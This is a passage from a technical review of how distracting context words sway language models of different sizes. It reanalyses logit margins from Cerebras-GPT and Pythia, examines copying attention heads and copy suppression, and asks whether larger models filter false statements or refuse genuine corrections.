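The margins in the first three rows below come from the Cerebras-GPT averages that Kukreja and colleagues published. The odds are calculated from those margins and don't appear in their paper.

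| After a random word | 111M | 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Margin without the word | 6.27 | 10.42 |
| Final margin | 5.54 | 8.24 |
| Change in margin | −0.73 | −2.18 |
| Distractor's odds against the gold answer, without the word | 1 to 530 | 1 to 33,500 |
| The same odds with the word | 1 to 255 | 1 to 3,800 |
| Factor by which the word multiplies the odds | 2.1 | 8.8 |

The stray word multiplies the distractor's odds by 8.8 in the larger model, compared with 2.1 in the small one. But the distractor's odds start much lower in the larger model, and even after the increase, its odds against the right answer are about 15 times lower than in the small model. The change in margin therefore measures how sensitive a model is to stray words, but predicting whether the stray word will beat the right answer requires the final margin.

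However, the final margin is no larger in the 13B model than in the 1.3B model. It is 8.24 in both, even though the margin without the random word rises from 9.41 to 10.42. A single random word therefore cancels the entire gain in margin from the larger size.

Some of the growth in damage may come from larger models spreading their logits further apart. If the 13B model's logits were the 111M model's multiplied by a constant, every margin and every change in margin would grow by the same factor. The margin without the random word grows by a factor of 1.66, which would raise the damage from 0.73 to about 1.2. The measured damage is 2.18, so spreading alone doesn't explain the random-word trend. It could explain the trend for irrelevant statements, where the margin without context grows by a factor of 1.65 and the damage by only 1.49. This check is rough because the margin also grows as larger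 models have learned more, but it suggests that the irrelevant condition is weaker evidence for stronger copying than its positive exponent implies.

### Averages hide the worst prompts

The odds in the table come from averages of logits. This is common practice; *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), for example, converts an average logit difference of 3.5 into a ratio of about 33. The result is the geometric mean of the odds over all the prompts, which describes a typical prompt but can miss a few where the model strongly prefers the wrong word. If nine prompts have a margin of 10 and one has a margin of −7.6, the average is 8.24, the same as in the 13B model, but on the tenth prompt the random word is about 2,000 times as probable as the right answer.

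Niu and colleagues published average probabilities as well as average logits, so the two can be compared. In Llama-3.1-8B, the gold answer's logit exceeds the distractor's by an average of 8.33 after a random word. A margin of that size makes the gold answer about 4,100 times as likely as the distractor. But the average probabilities are 34% for the gold answer and 0.35% for the distractor, a ratio of only 96. A small share of prompts with unusually likely distractors probably accounts for most of the difference between the two ratios. Kukreja and colleagues' tables list neither probabilities nor the spread of the logits, so we can't tell from them whether such prompts become rarer or more common as models grow.

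### Final margins rise after every kind of context

The table gives the average final margin in the smallest and largest model of each family. A negative number means the distractor scores higher on average. The margins listed for Pythia don't match the differences between the listed scores, so the Pythia column uses those differences instead.

| Context | Cerebras-GPT, 111M to 13B | Pythia, 410M to 12B |
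|---|---|---|
| Related | −4.09 to 4.37 | 1.59 to 3.73 |
| Irrelevant | 3.33 to 5.96 | 7.37 to 9.03 |
| Random | 5.54 to 8.24 | 7.47 to 8.95 |
| Counterfactual | −5.53 to 1.03 | 1.95 to 5.47 |

The largest model has the higher final margin in all eight comparisons, and also in the margins that the preprint lists for Pythia. On average, then, the right answer scores higher relative to the distractor in the largest models, even after the kinds of context that shift logits toward the distractor more as model size increases.

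The direction of a trend is also a poor guide to which context is more likely to cause a wrong answer. Larger models improve most after false statements, but the right answer is still behind the false one in six of the seven Cerebras-GPT models and only just ahead in the 13B model. After a random word, the right answer is comfortably ahead at every size.

The "four times more resistant" figure for false statements is a ratio of logit shifts. The corresponding ratio for changes in margin (6.50 to 1.07) is about six. The false statement multiplies the odds of the false answer over the right one by about 665 in the smallest model and 2.9 in the largest. These figures all describe the same improvement, and none is a ratio of error rates.

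A larger model can have a smaller final margin between the gold answer and a random word. In the Llama-2 results from Niu and colleagues, the random word's logit shift is twice as large in the 13B model as in the 7B model (3.91 against 1.89). The gold answer's logit falls further in the 7B model, so the reduction in margin is only about a quarter larger at 13B (5.01 against 4.07). The final margin is still lower in the 13B model (5.87 against 7.04), so the larger model in this pair is less secure against a random word.

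### Where the changes in shift come from

The table, calculated from the published averages, shows how much of the change in the distractor's shift between the smallest and largest models comes from its score with the context and how much comes from its score without it. A fall in the score without context counts as a positive contribution because it makes the shift larger.

| Family and context | Change in shift | Part from the score with context | Part from the score without context |
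|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras-GPT, related | −3.16 | −2.71 | −0.45 |
| Cerebras-GPT, irrelevant | +1.59 | +1.14 | +0.45 |
| Cerebras-GPT, random | +1.14 | +0.57 | +0.57 |
| Cerebras-GPT, counterfactual | −7.40 | −4.86 | −2.54 |
| Pythia, related | −1.10 | +0.49 | −1.59 |
| Pythia, irrelevant | +0.63 | +0.67 | −0.04 |
| Pythia, random | +1.10 | +1.21 | −0.11 |
| Pythia, counterfactual | −2.79 | −2.00 | −0.79 |

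Half of the rise for random words in Cerebras-GPT comes from a lower starting score, but none of the rise in Pythia does. Pythia is therefore better evidence that larger models score a random word higher once it is in the prompt.

In Pythia, the distractor's score after a related statement rises with model size, from 11.58 to 12.07. The shift shrinks only because the distractor's score without the statement rises by more. The negative exponent for this condition is therefore poor evidence that larger Pythia models suppress the distractor.

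However, this split depends even more on the logits' arbitrary zero point than the shift does. If all of a larger model's logits were 1 higher for both prompts, the shift would stay the same, but one part would rise by 1 and the other would fall by 1. Such an offset doesn't affect margins. For a random word in Cerebras-GPT, the margin grows with model size by 4.15 without the word in the prompt and by only 2.70 with it, and the 1.45 difference is the extra damage.

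For false statements, the results look more favourable when measured by margins than by the split. The false answer's higher starting score accounts for about a third of the fall in its shift, but the right answer's starting score rises more, by 3.67 logits against 2.54. The margin without context therefore grows by 1.13 logits and the final margin by 6.56, so the false answer's higher starting score explains none of the improvement in the margin.

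### Earlier disputes over scaling and measurement

Other claims about scale have also depended on the choice of measure. Some abilities seem absent in small models and then appear abruptly in larger ones, a pattern known as emergence. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the abruptness often comes from how answers are scored. Suppose an answer has five digits and counts as correct only if all five are right. If a model's accuracy on each digit improves from 50% to 90%, its score jumps from 3% to 59%, while the average number of wrong digits falls from 2.5 to 0.5.

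They tested this on arithmetic with OpenAI's GPT-3 models. When they scored the same outputs by the number of edits needed to correct each answer, instead of by all-or-nothing accuracy, the jump became a smooth improvement. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two all-or-nothing scores.

Later work narrowed the claim that emergence comes from the choice of metric. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored models on multiple-choice exams using accuracy and two continuous measures, and the sudden improvement appeared in all three. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains only some reported cases of emergence.

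The random-word result is different because all the measures compared here are continuous, and the trend appears in both logit shift and change in margin. The final margin shows the opposite trend because it reflects everything the model has learned about the question, as well as its response to the stray word.

Margins are harder to predict for larger models than the log-probability of the right choice alone. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) examined five model families, including Cerebras-GPT and Pythia. For about 90% of the questions in a science set, the log-probability of the right choice had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute. When the score also depended on the probabilities of the listed wrong choices, only 40% of the questions had a correlation that high. The wrong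 choices' probabilities fluctuate less predictably with scale, and a margin includes one of them.

### How well the power laws fit

Kukreja and colleagues count a fit as strong evidence for a power law if R² is above 0.8 and p is below 0.01. The fits for all four Cerebras-GPT shifts meet both thresholds. But a power law needs positive numbers, and some of the quantities they fitted are negative.

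The final margin after related statements rises with every step in model size, from −4.09 to 4.37, but their table shows no trend, with an exponent of +0.08 and an R² of 0.055. Fitting a line to the absolute values reproduces that exponent, which suggests that they dropped the minus signs. Without the signs, a margin that climbs through zero appears to fall and then rise. Absolute values also reproduce the exponent of −0.59 for the final margin after false statements, which makes an improvement look like a decline. The exponents for the distractor's shift don't have this problem, since all those shifts are positive.

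The checks on scores without context have similar problems. In Cerebras-GPT, the average scores for random and irrelevant distractors are negative at every model size, so no power law can describe them. The paper also overlooks an upward trend in the scores for counterfactual distractors that meets its own test for strong evidence, with an R² of 0.83 and a p-value of about 0.004.

The argument that the four sets of questions are equally difficult rests on the exponents of the gold answer's logit, but an exponent fitted to a raw logit depends on where zero is set, which is arbitrary. In the random-word set, adding 10 to every logit would cut the exponent between the smallest and largest models from 0.12 to 0.05 without changing any prediction. The difficulty of choosing between the two answers also differs greatly across the sets. Without any context, the 13B model's logit for the gold answer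 is 10.42 higher than its logit for the random word, but only 2.10 higher than its logit for the plausible false answer.

A better test of the main fits is whether a line through the smaller models predicts the largest one. The table shows refits of the distractor's shift on the five Cerebras-GPT models up to 2.7B and the four Pythia models up to 2.8B.

| Context | Cerebras-GPT 13B, predicted / measured | Pythia 12B, predicted / measured |
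|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 1.56 / 2.30 | 2.04 / 2.06 |
| Related | 3.75 / 3.90 | 3.75 / 3.69 |
| Irrelevant | 5.61 / 4.61 | 3.03 / 2.72 |
| Random | 2.23 / 1.97 | 2.68 / 2.78 |

The Pythia predictions are good, and the one for false statements is almost exact. In Cerebras-GPT, all four trends are weaker than predicted. The counterfactual curve fits worst, with a slope of about −0.43 up to 2.7 billion parameters and −0.04 from there to 13 billion.

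Researchers disagree about how far to trust fits like these for measures of behaviour. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18. The same task sometimes showed a different type of trend under a different set-up, such as a different number of answer choices. They urge researchers to plot the data and check the regression every time, which would catch bends like the one in the Cerebras-GPT curve.

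Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They found that a power law in training compute describes the negative logarithm of accuracy well on twelve benchmarks, provided the ratio of training tokens to parameters stays fixed. When they fitted it to smaller training runs and predicted runs with up to 6.7 times the compute, the average error was about 2 percentage points. Cerebras-GPT also uses a fixed ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, the same as in this test, so its design suits a power law.

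Krajewski and colleagues ran 130 training experiments, while each entrainment curve has only six or seven points, one per model. Chance differences between training runs can also be large. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that when models were trained on addition from different random seeds, their results fell into two separate clusters, even on a continuous measure. With only one run at each size, the flattening of the Cerebras-GPT curve after 2.7 billion parameters could be a real limit on the trend or chance variation in two or three training runs.

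## Mechanical copying and the attention heads behind it

Kukreja and colleagues inferred from output scores alone that mechanical copying, in which a model raises a token's score because the token occurred in the prompt, strengthens as models grow. Other researchers have switched off attention heads to see which ones copy, and their results only partly fit that conclusion.

### What counts as copying

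The word "because" makes the definition hard to apply, since other causes can also make a word more likely after it appears. One test is to replace the word with another and check whether the replacement becomes more likely instead.

Models readily copy a random word. If "Telescope." replaces "Calculator." in front of a question, the probability of "Telescope" rises instead. Models also copy from repeated nonsense strings, completing the second "Category 40 ids node" with whatever token followed the first. But this copying depends on position. If the token was "struction", it becomes likely right after the second "node" and not elsewhere.

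Copying can occur alongside other effects. When a user asks for a quotation, the output changes if the quoted sentence changes, so the model is copying, but the request also makes those words likely. An irrelevant true sentence such as "Dolphins are mammals" makes the word "mammals" more likely, and its meaning may also make other animal words more likely. Separating these two effects would require tracking related words that the prompt doesn't contain.

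Copying is useful when the answer should contain the copied word, such as a phone number, a variable name in a program or a name from a retrieved document. Copying a word that is irrelevant to the answer is a failure. The operation may be the same in both cases, so less copying isn't necessarily better.

Even the boost to a random word may be partly justified. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, point out that most English words become more probable later in a text once they have appeared in it. A text that begins with "Calculator" is more likely than most to mention calculators again. This tendency could explain part of the boost, which Niu and colleagues treat as purely mechanical. But it is a poor reason to expect "calculator" immediately after "The capital of Germany is". A model that made earlier words more probable, but adjusted too little for where they were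 likely to recur, would show entrainment.

### Induction heads

The best-understood copying mechanism is the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues described in 2021 in very small models. It needs a sequence that repeats, and it works together with a head in an earlier layer:

1. The earlier head passes information about each token to the position after it. In "node struction", the position of "struction" now holds a record that "node" came just before.
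2. When "node" appears again, the induction head searches the prompt for a position whose record matches "node", and finds "struction".
3. The induction head copies "struction" to the output, which raises its logit as the next token.

Induction heads copy tokens regardless of what they mean, so researchers can find these heads with random text. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, feed a model 50 random tokens and then the same 50 again. At each token in the second copy, an induction head should attend to the token that came next in the first copy. A head's induction score, from 0 to 1, is the average share of its attention that goes to that next token.

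Olsson and colleagues found in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that induction heads form during a short window in training. Over the same window, the model gets better at predicting a sequence the second time it occurs, but worse at predicting a token that breaks the pattern, when a familiar word is followed by something new.

Copying doesn't depend on a handful of heads. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that disabling a model's five strongest induction heads removed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the benefit of having seen a random block of text before, depending on the model.

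This mechanism doesn't explain copying in the random-word prompts, because the search in step 2 has nothing to match. Some heads must therefore promote earlier words without a match. These could be induction heads that also do this, or different heads.

### Finding the entrainment heads

Niu and colleagues searched for such heads in Llama-3.1-8B by learning which of its 1,024 heads to switch off. They multiplied each head's output by a mask value of 1 (keep) or 0 (remove). Gradient descent can't adjust a value that jumps between 0 and 1, so they gave each head an adjustable number $l_i$ that sets the probability $\sigma(l_i)$ of keeping it. During training, they sampled masks from these probabilities and updated each $l_i$ as if the rounding to 0 or 1 had not happened.

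The training objective combines the margin with the share of heads kept:

$$\ell(g) - \ell(d) + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i} \sigma(l_i)$$

Here $g$ is the gold answer, $d$ is the distractor, $|H|$ is the number of heads and $\lambda = 1$. The paper presents this as a loss to minimise, but minimising it would favour the distractor, so the search must have maximised it to make the margin as large as possible while removing few heads.

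They ran the search separately for each of 15 relations, using related statements as context, and tested the masks on held-out facts. For capital cities, the search removed 36 heads.

| Average on capital-city questions | All heads, no context | All heads, with context | 36 heads removed, no context | 36 heads removed, with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold answer's logit | 19.51 | 20.68 | 19.49 | 21.21 |
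| Distractor's logit | 8.75 | 12.99 | 7.87 | 8.01 |
| Margin | 10.76 | 7.69 | 11.62 | 13.20 |
| Distractor's rank | 1,757 | 37 | 1,707 | 1,290 |

Removing the 36 heads cuts the related statement's boost to the distractor's logit from 4.24 to 0.14, while its boost to the gold answer's logit rises from 1.17 to 1.72. These heads therefore account for most of the distractor's boost and none of the gold answer's, which suggests that a model could stop boosting the distractor and still benefit from the statement.

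Across the 15 relations, the search removed between 30 and 110 heads, or 2.9% to 10.7% of the total. (The paper's caption gives the lower end as 3.2%, but its entry for national languages is 30 heads, which is 2.9%.) The margin with context grew in every relation, for instance from 3.94 to 14.68 for companies and their headquarters.

Some of these gains are too large for a mask that only stops copying. If the removed heads did nothing but promote the distractor, removing them should roughly restore the margin that the model has without any context. In all 15 relations the new margin is higher than that. For products and the companies that make them, the average margin is about 9.2 without context, 3.6 with a related statement and 16.5 after the removal of 110 heads. The objective explains why. Removing one head costs only about 0.001 logits during training, so the search had reason to remove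 any head whose absence helped the margin, whether or not it copied. (Niu and colleagues applied a stiffer price, 0.1 logits per head, when they chose which training checkpoint to use.)

At least some of the heads seem to carry associations as well as copy. In the example where a statement that Germany's capital is Moscow came before a question about Nigeria, removing the 36 heads dropped "Moscow" from 4th place to 68th. It also dropped "Berlin", which isn't in the prompt, from 2nd to 53rd.

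Niu and colleagues conclude that entrainment heads are specific to a relation rather than general to the model. The evidence for this is mixed. Removing the capital-city heads also raises the margin in all 14 other relations. The margin rises to 13.27 for largest cities, almost as high as when that relation's own heads are removed (13.35), but only to 6.81 for company headquarters. Repeating the search for capital cities five times gave sets of 60 to 96 heads. Any two of these sets shared between 32% and 55% of the heads that appeared in either, far more than the 3% to 5% expected by chance. But the sets for this one relation still vary so much between runs that some of the difference between relations must come from the search.

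The side effects of removing the capital-city heads look modest. Average accuracy on ten subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, fell from 56.3% to 55.5%. On other relations, without distracting context, the right answer was in the top ten about as often as before, except for landmarks and their continents, where the rate fell from 97% to 83%. The paper's top-3 results are less trustworthy because, for the altered model, they are identical to the top-10 results in all 15 relations, which looks like a mistake in the table.

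The search located heads that matter when a related statement precedes the question. It never used random words, so whether the same heads promote "Calculator" remains untested.

### Heads shared across relations

Liu and Chu looked for heads that matter in many relations. They trained a mask for each of 16 relations in six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The shared set consisted of heads removed by at least 8 of the 16 masks, which were 2% to 4% of each model's heads.

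Their objective avoids the overshooting in the earlier search. Its main term levels off once the model's natural answer is more likely than the sentence in the context, and another term penalises changes to the predictions the model makes without context.

They measured entrainment as the rise in average log-probability per token when the model repeats the whole context sentence. Removing the shared heads cut the six-model average from 2.02 to 1.11, while removing the same number of random heads left it at 2.01. The masks for individual relations cut it to 0.05. The shared heads account for a little under half of the effect on average, but the proportion ranges from 31% in base Llama-3.1-8B to 58% in base Mistral-7B.

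This measure probably gives induction heads a large role. When the model scores "France" in a repeated "Paris is part of France", the context already contains "Paris is part of" twice, which is the cue that induction heads respond to. The shared heads may therefore reflect sequence copying more than the boost to a lone word.

Removing the heads reduced entrainment much more than it improved the models' answers. With a distracting statement in the prompt, average accuracy rose from 60.7% to 64.5%, compared with 77.5% for unaltered models without the statement. The masks for individual relations removed nearly all the entrainment but raised accuracy only to 62.1%, perhaps because they also did more damage (without context, they lowered accuracy by 6.8 percentage points). Copying may therefore not be the main cause of a distracted model's errors.

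### Verbatim copying and copying by meaning

A model can repeat a sentence token by token or restate its meaning. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found that largely separate attention heads do these two jobs in four models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B.

The heads were identified using prompts in which a string of random tokens is followed by an item and then repeated, so that copying the earlier sequence would produce the item next. A corrupted version has different tokens in its first half, which leaves nothing to copy. The output of one head at a time was transplanted from the intact prompt into the corrupted one to measure what became more probable.

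For token heads, the item was another random token, and the score was the rise in that token's probability. For concept heads, the item was a name or word of several tokens, such as "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". The transplant took place before the first token, and the score was the rise in the probability of the second, "ax". A head that makes "ax" more likely that far ahead is probably carrying the whole word. As a check, Feucht and colleagues repeated this test with strings of random tokens, and the largest effects were at least three times smaller.

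Token heads attend to the next token to copy, while concept heads attend to the end of the word, where models tend to store its meaning. Few heads score highly on both measures.

Feucht and colleagues then disabled each kind while the models worked through lists of ten words.

| Task | Token heads removed | Concept heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Copying nonsense tokens | Fails | Little change |
| Copying English words | Little change | Little change |
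| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Little change | Accuracy drops |

A model can still copy English words after either removal because it can copy them by either route. With 32 token heads removed, Llama-2-7B paraphrased a sentence that it would normally have repeated exactly. When asked to copy a short program, Llama-3-8B rewrote the loop in an equivalent but more compact form.

Another transplant shows that the concept heads pass on a word's meaning without its language. When Feucht and colleagues moved the heads' outputs from a prompt translating Spanish into Italian to one translating Japanese into Chinese, Llama-2-7B produced the Chinese translation of the Spanish word.

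These results are good evidence that verbatim copying and copying by meaning can be separated, at least in the Llama and OLMo models. Removing token heads gave less clear results in Pythia, which is unfortunate because Pythia is one of the two families in which Kukreja and colleagues found opposite trends.

Concept heads pass on the content of a false statement, whereas the proposed semantic filter would reduce its influence, so the concept route is not that filter. After "The capital of Germany is Munich", both routes would probably promote "Munich". The four models are all about the same size, so the study can't show whether either route strengthens with scale.

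### A head that suppresses copying

Some heads do lower the scores of words already in the prompt. McDougall and colleagues studied one of them closely, head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small, a model with 117 million parameters. They call its behaviour copy suppression, and their example is the text "All's fair in love and":

1. Earlier layers predict that the next word is "love", which is already in the text.
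2. The head detects this prediction and attends back to "love".
3. The head lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for the right word, "war".

They checked the steps against the model's weights. For 85% of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to the token makes it one of the ten that the head suppresses most. They then deleted everything the head does except copy suppression, and what remained accounted for 76.9% of the head's original effect on the model's predictions across ordinary web text.

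This shows that a model can contain a mechanism that counteracts copying, but its trigger differs from that of the proposed filter. The head responds when earlier layers predict a word already in the prompt, and it doesn't need to compare that word with stored facts.

Even so, copy suppression might produce some of what looks like filtering. "Munich" is a strong prediction after "The capital of Germany is Munich. The capital of Germany is", so the head would probably suppress it. "Calculator" remains a very weak prediction even after it appears in the prompt, so the head would suppress it much less. If copy suppression became stronger in larger models, the effect of false statements could shrink while the effect of random words kept growing, without any check against the facts about Germany stored in the model.

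That is only a hypothesis. McDougall and colleagues found signs of copy suppression in GPT-2 Medium and weaker signs in Pythia, but they did not work out the mechanism in those models or measure a trend with size. They also say they can't predict exactly when the head acts or how strongly.

Copy suppression can also make a copying head look less important than it is in experiments that remove it. In a task where GPT-2 Small has to repeat the right name, McDougall and colleagues disabled the three main heads that copy it. Two suppressing heads then had less to suppress, which accounted for 39% of the rest of the model's compensation for the loss.

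### Why copying might grow with size

Kukreja and colleagues cite the flipped-label results of Wei and colleagues as evidence that copying grows with model size, but those results concern a different ability. When a prompt contains 16 film reviews marked "positive" and 16 marked "negative", both labels occur equally often, so a mechanism that promotes words just because they appear in the prompt would favour neither. To follow the flipped labels, a model has to work out which kind of review goes with which label. A larger model could get better at this without giving any more weight to an irrelevant word such as "Calculator".

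Flipped-label learning also depends on factors other than model size. When every label was flipped, the original GPT-3 models' accuracy fell to that of random guessing but not below it, so they had stopped relying on the labels' usual meanings without adopting the new ones. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that instruction tuning weakens the ability to follow flipped labels, and that further training on examples with arbitrary symbols as labels restores it at every model size tested.

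Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, offer a theory that addresses the question more directly. (They are a different group from the Shi and colleagues who introduced the term "distraction".) They propose that small models use only the most important features of the input, while larger models also use minor features and so pick up more noise.

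They prove this for a simplified attention model that learns to predict numbers from examples in its prompt. Its size is $r$, the number of features it can use, and the best model of size $r$ uses the $r$ features that vary most. After long pretraining, its error on a prompt with $M$ examples is approximately

$$L \approx R + \frac{1}{M}\left[(r+1)S + rR + r\sigma^2\right]$$

Here $S$ is the strength of the signal in the features the model uses, $R$ is the strength of the signal in the features it leaves out, and $\sigma^2$ is the amount of random noise in the examples' labels. A larger $r$ reduces $R$, because the model leaves out less of the signal, but it also multiplies the noise.

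Suppose four features contain all the signal, so that $R = 0$, and let $S = 1$, $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $M = 16$. A model with $r = 4$ has an error of $(5 + 4)/16 \approx 0.56$. A model with $r = 8$ has an error of $(9 + 8)/16 \approx 1.06$, because its four extra features contribute only noise. With 160 examples, the difference between the two errors would shrink from 0.5 to 0.05. If the extra features did matter to the answer, the larger model could have the lower error.

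Shi and colleagues prove a similar result for a model with several attention heads, where size means the number of heads. They also tested Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on five classification tasks, flipping a growing share of the labels. The larger models did better with correct labels and lost more accuracy as the share of flipped labels rose. This only partly fits the theory, which assumes random noise. When all the labels are flipped, they follow a consistent rule, and a model that follows it has learned something from the prompt.

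Another of their tests addresses irrelevant context more directly. They attached an unrelated sentence to a film review and measured attention in the last layer of two Llama-2 models across 100 prompts. The 13B model attended mainly to the review, while the 70B model attended to both sentences. This result matches the theory's prediction, but it comes from two models and one layer, and attention to a sentence doesn't show how much the sentence affects the output.

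The theory would also need a further step to explain entrainment. It gives a reason to expect that irrelevant text disturbs larger models more, but the noise it describes makes answers less accurate in no particular direction. It doesn't explain why a specific word from the prompt, such as "Calculator", becomes likelier.

### Measurements of heads at different sizes

The most direct test would be to measure the copying heads in models of several sizes. Yin and Steinhardt come closest to this, having studied twelve models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, including seven from the Pythia family. They found similar induction scores across sizes, although the highest score in a model rose slightly with size and the average among its top 2% of heads fell slightly.

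This doesn't look like copying that strengthens with scale, but it doesn't rule that out. Larger models usually have more heads, so the top 2% is about one head in Pythia-70M and about 20 in Pythia-6.9B. Twenty heads with the same score could have a larger combined effect than one. Also, the score measures where a head attends, not how much it changes the output.

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task, such as "give the opposite of this word". They removed each kind while sparing heads that scored highly as both. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads hurt it badly. The gap widened with model size. So larger models' greater skill at learning from examples, which Kukreja and colleagues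 cite as a sign of stronger pattern matching, seems to depend mostly on heads that don't copy tokens.

A model's design, as well as its size, affects how much it relies on induction heads. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compares ordinary models with ones that gained layers during training or that run some layers repeatedly. Removing induction heads harmed the ordinary models less than the others, so a trend across models of different designs could reflect design as much as size.

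None of these studies shows whether the heads behind entrainment grow stronger with scale. Niu and colleagues searched for entrainment heads in one model, Liu and Chu in models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and Yin and Steinhardt measured a kind of copying that requires a repeated cue. A direct test would repeat the mask search with random words in every Pythia model, then compare how much of each distractor's logit shift the heads account for. Pythia's 1-billion-parameter model has 128 heads, while its 410-million-parameter model has 384. Using Pythia would therefore help separate the effect of model size from that of the number of heads.

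## Semantic filtering: resisting an error or refusing a correction

With stronger semantic filtering, a language model is less influenced by context that conflicts with its stored knowledge or doesn't answer the query. Kukreja and colleagues treat this as resistance to misinformation, but whether it is an improvement depends on whether the context is true.

Suppose the prompt contains "The capital of Germany is Munich". A model that still answers "Berlin" has resisted an error. Now suppose the prompt contains "The capital of Burundi is Gitega". Burundi moved its political capital from Bujumbura to Gitega in 2019, so a model trained mostly on older text has probably stored "Bujumbura". If it still gives that answer, it has refused a correction. The two statements have the same form, and both contradict what the model has stored.

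*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives a more recent example. Argentina won the men's football World Cup in 2022 and lost the 2026 final to Spain, so a model trained before that final can name the current champions only if the prompt overrides its stored answer.

### Resistance without filtering

A model could also resist a false statement by ignoring the context. It would answer "Berlin" despite the false sentence about Munich, but it would also answer "Bujumbura" despite the correct sentence about Gitega. Wu, Wu and Zou point out in *ClashEval* (2024) that a test with only false contexts can't detect this, because a model that never used the context would get a perfect score.

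Confidence in stored knowledge can also make a model resist an error. Suppose the false sentence raises the logit of "Munich" from 6 to 9 in two models and leaves the logit of "Berlin" unchanged, at 8 in the first model and 12 in the second. The first model now ranks "Munich" higher, while the second still ranks "Berlin" higher. The sentence had the same influence on both models, so the second hasn't filtered anything. A correct final answer is therefore weak evidence of filtering.

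Filtering also differs from judging a source. A person who doubts that Gitega is Burundi's capital can check who wrote the sentence and when. A bare sentence in a prompt doesn't include that information, so the model can only compare it with stored knowledge, which a recent change contradicts just as a falsehood does. The claim's plausibility may help a little, but no model could reliably distinguish a correction from an error using the sentence alone.

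### Meaning or relevance

Kukreja and colleagues call related and counterfactual contexts "semantic" and the other two kinds "non-semantic". The second label fits "Telescope." but not irrelevant statements such as "Copper conducts electricity" or "Shakespeare wrote Hamlet", which have a meaning and a truth value even though their pull grows with model size.

Conflict with stored knowledge doesn't separate the two groups either. "Dolphins are mammals" probably doesn't contradict anything a model has stored, which might explain why no filter acts on it. But the pull of related statements falls as models get larger even for "The capital of France is Paris", which doesn't contradict stored knowledge either.

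Relevance to the query separates the two groups, so it is a better label than meaning, but the experiment doesn't isolate its effect. Related and false statements also often repeat the query's wording, and their distractors are the right kind of answer. "Paris" and "Munich" are cities, as a capital must be, and "mammals" is not.

The examples of related contexts also vary. The introduction of *Better and Worse with Scale* uses "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" for the question about Germany, while the appendix uses "The capital of France is Paris", which repeats far more of the query. The published averages don't separate these two types of context. One could test relevance with a prompt such as "The 1972 Summer Olympics took place in Munich. The capital of Germany is", which keeps a plausible distractor but makes no claim about the capital. If the pull of "Munich" still grew with model size,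 the presence of a claim about the capital would matter more than the kind of word used as a distractor.

### Subtracting the effect of a bare word

The random-word condition measures copying when meaning has almost no effect. If copying adds the same amount to a distractor's logit in any context, subtracting the random-word shift from the false-statement shift leaves the effect of the false statement itself. Kukreja and colleagues don't make this subtraction. The differences below are new calculations from their published averages, and the last column uses irrelevant statements as the baseline instead.

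| Model | False statement minus random word | False statement minus irrelevant statement |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras-GPT 111M | 8.87 | 6.67 |
| Cerebras-GPT 1.3B | 3.26 | 0.38 |
| Cerebras-GPT 2.7B | 0.70 | −2.21 |
| Cerebras-GPT 13B | 0.33 | −2.31 |
| Pythia 410M | 3.17 | 2.76 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Pythia 6.9B | −0.02 | −0.35 |
| Pythia 12B | −0.72 | −0.66 |

With the random word as the baseline, an extra pull toward the false answer that fades with model size would be enough to explain the Cerebras-GPT results, so they don't require an active filter. In Pythia, the difference drops below zero. A fading pull can't cause that, so something in the largest model would have to be suppressing the false answer.

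This reasoning assumes that the effects are additive, which may not be true. In Pythia-12B, the false answer has a logit of 8.02 before any context, compared with 1.97 for the random word. If copying raises low logits more than high ones, the false answer would gain less even without a filter. The random word is also the only word in its context, whereas "Munich" is part of a sentence, which could reduce the attention it gets. Finally, −0.72 is a small difference to rely on with only one training run per model size.

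Using irrelevant statements as the baseline solves the sentence problem, since both contexts are then full sentences. With this baseline, the difference drops below zero in both families, and it drops further in Cerebras-GPT. So whether the Cerebras-GPT results suggest suppression depends on the baseline. This baseline doesn't fix the unequal starting scores, because irrelevant distractors also start far below false answers.

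Margins also seem to favour suppression, but part of the effect comes from a higher logit for the right answer. In Cerebras-GPT, a false statement cuts the right answer's margin by 5.77 logits more than a random word does in the smallest model, but by 1.11 less in the largest. In Pythia, the difference goes from 0.37 more in the smallest model to 3.70 less in the largest. However, in Pythia-12B, a false statement raises the right answer's logit by 3.34, probably because the form of a sentence like "The capital of Germany is Munich" shows that the answer should be a city, which doesn't require a filter.

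The subtraction is some evidence of active suppression in the larger models, but it can't distinguish a semantic filter from the kind of copy suppression that McDougall and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small.

### Copying the city or following the claim

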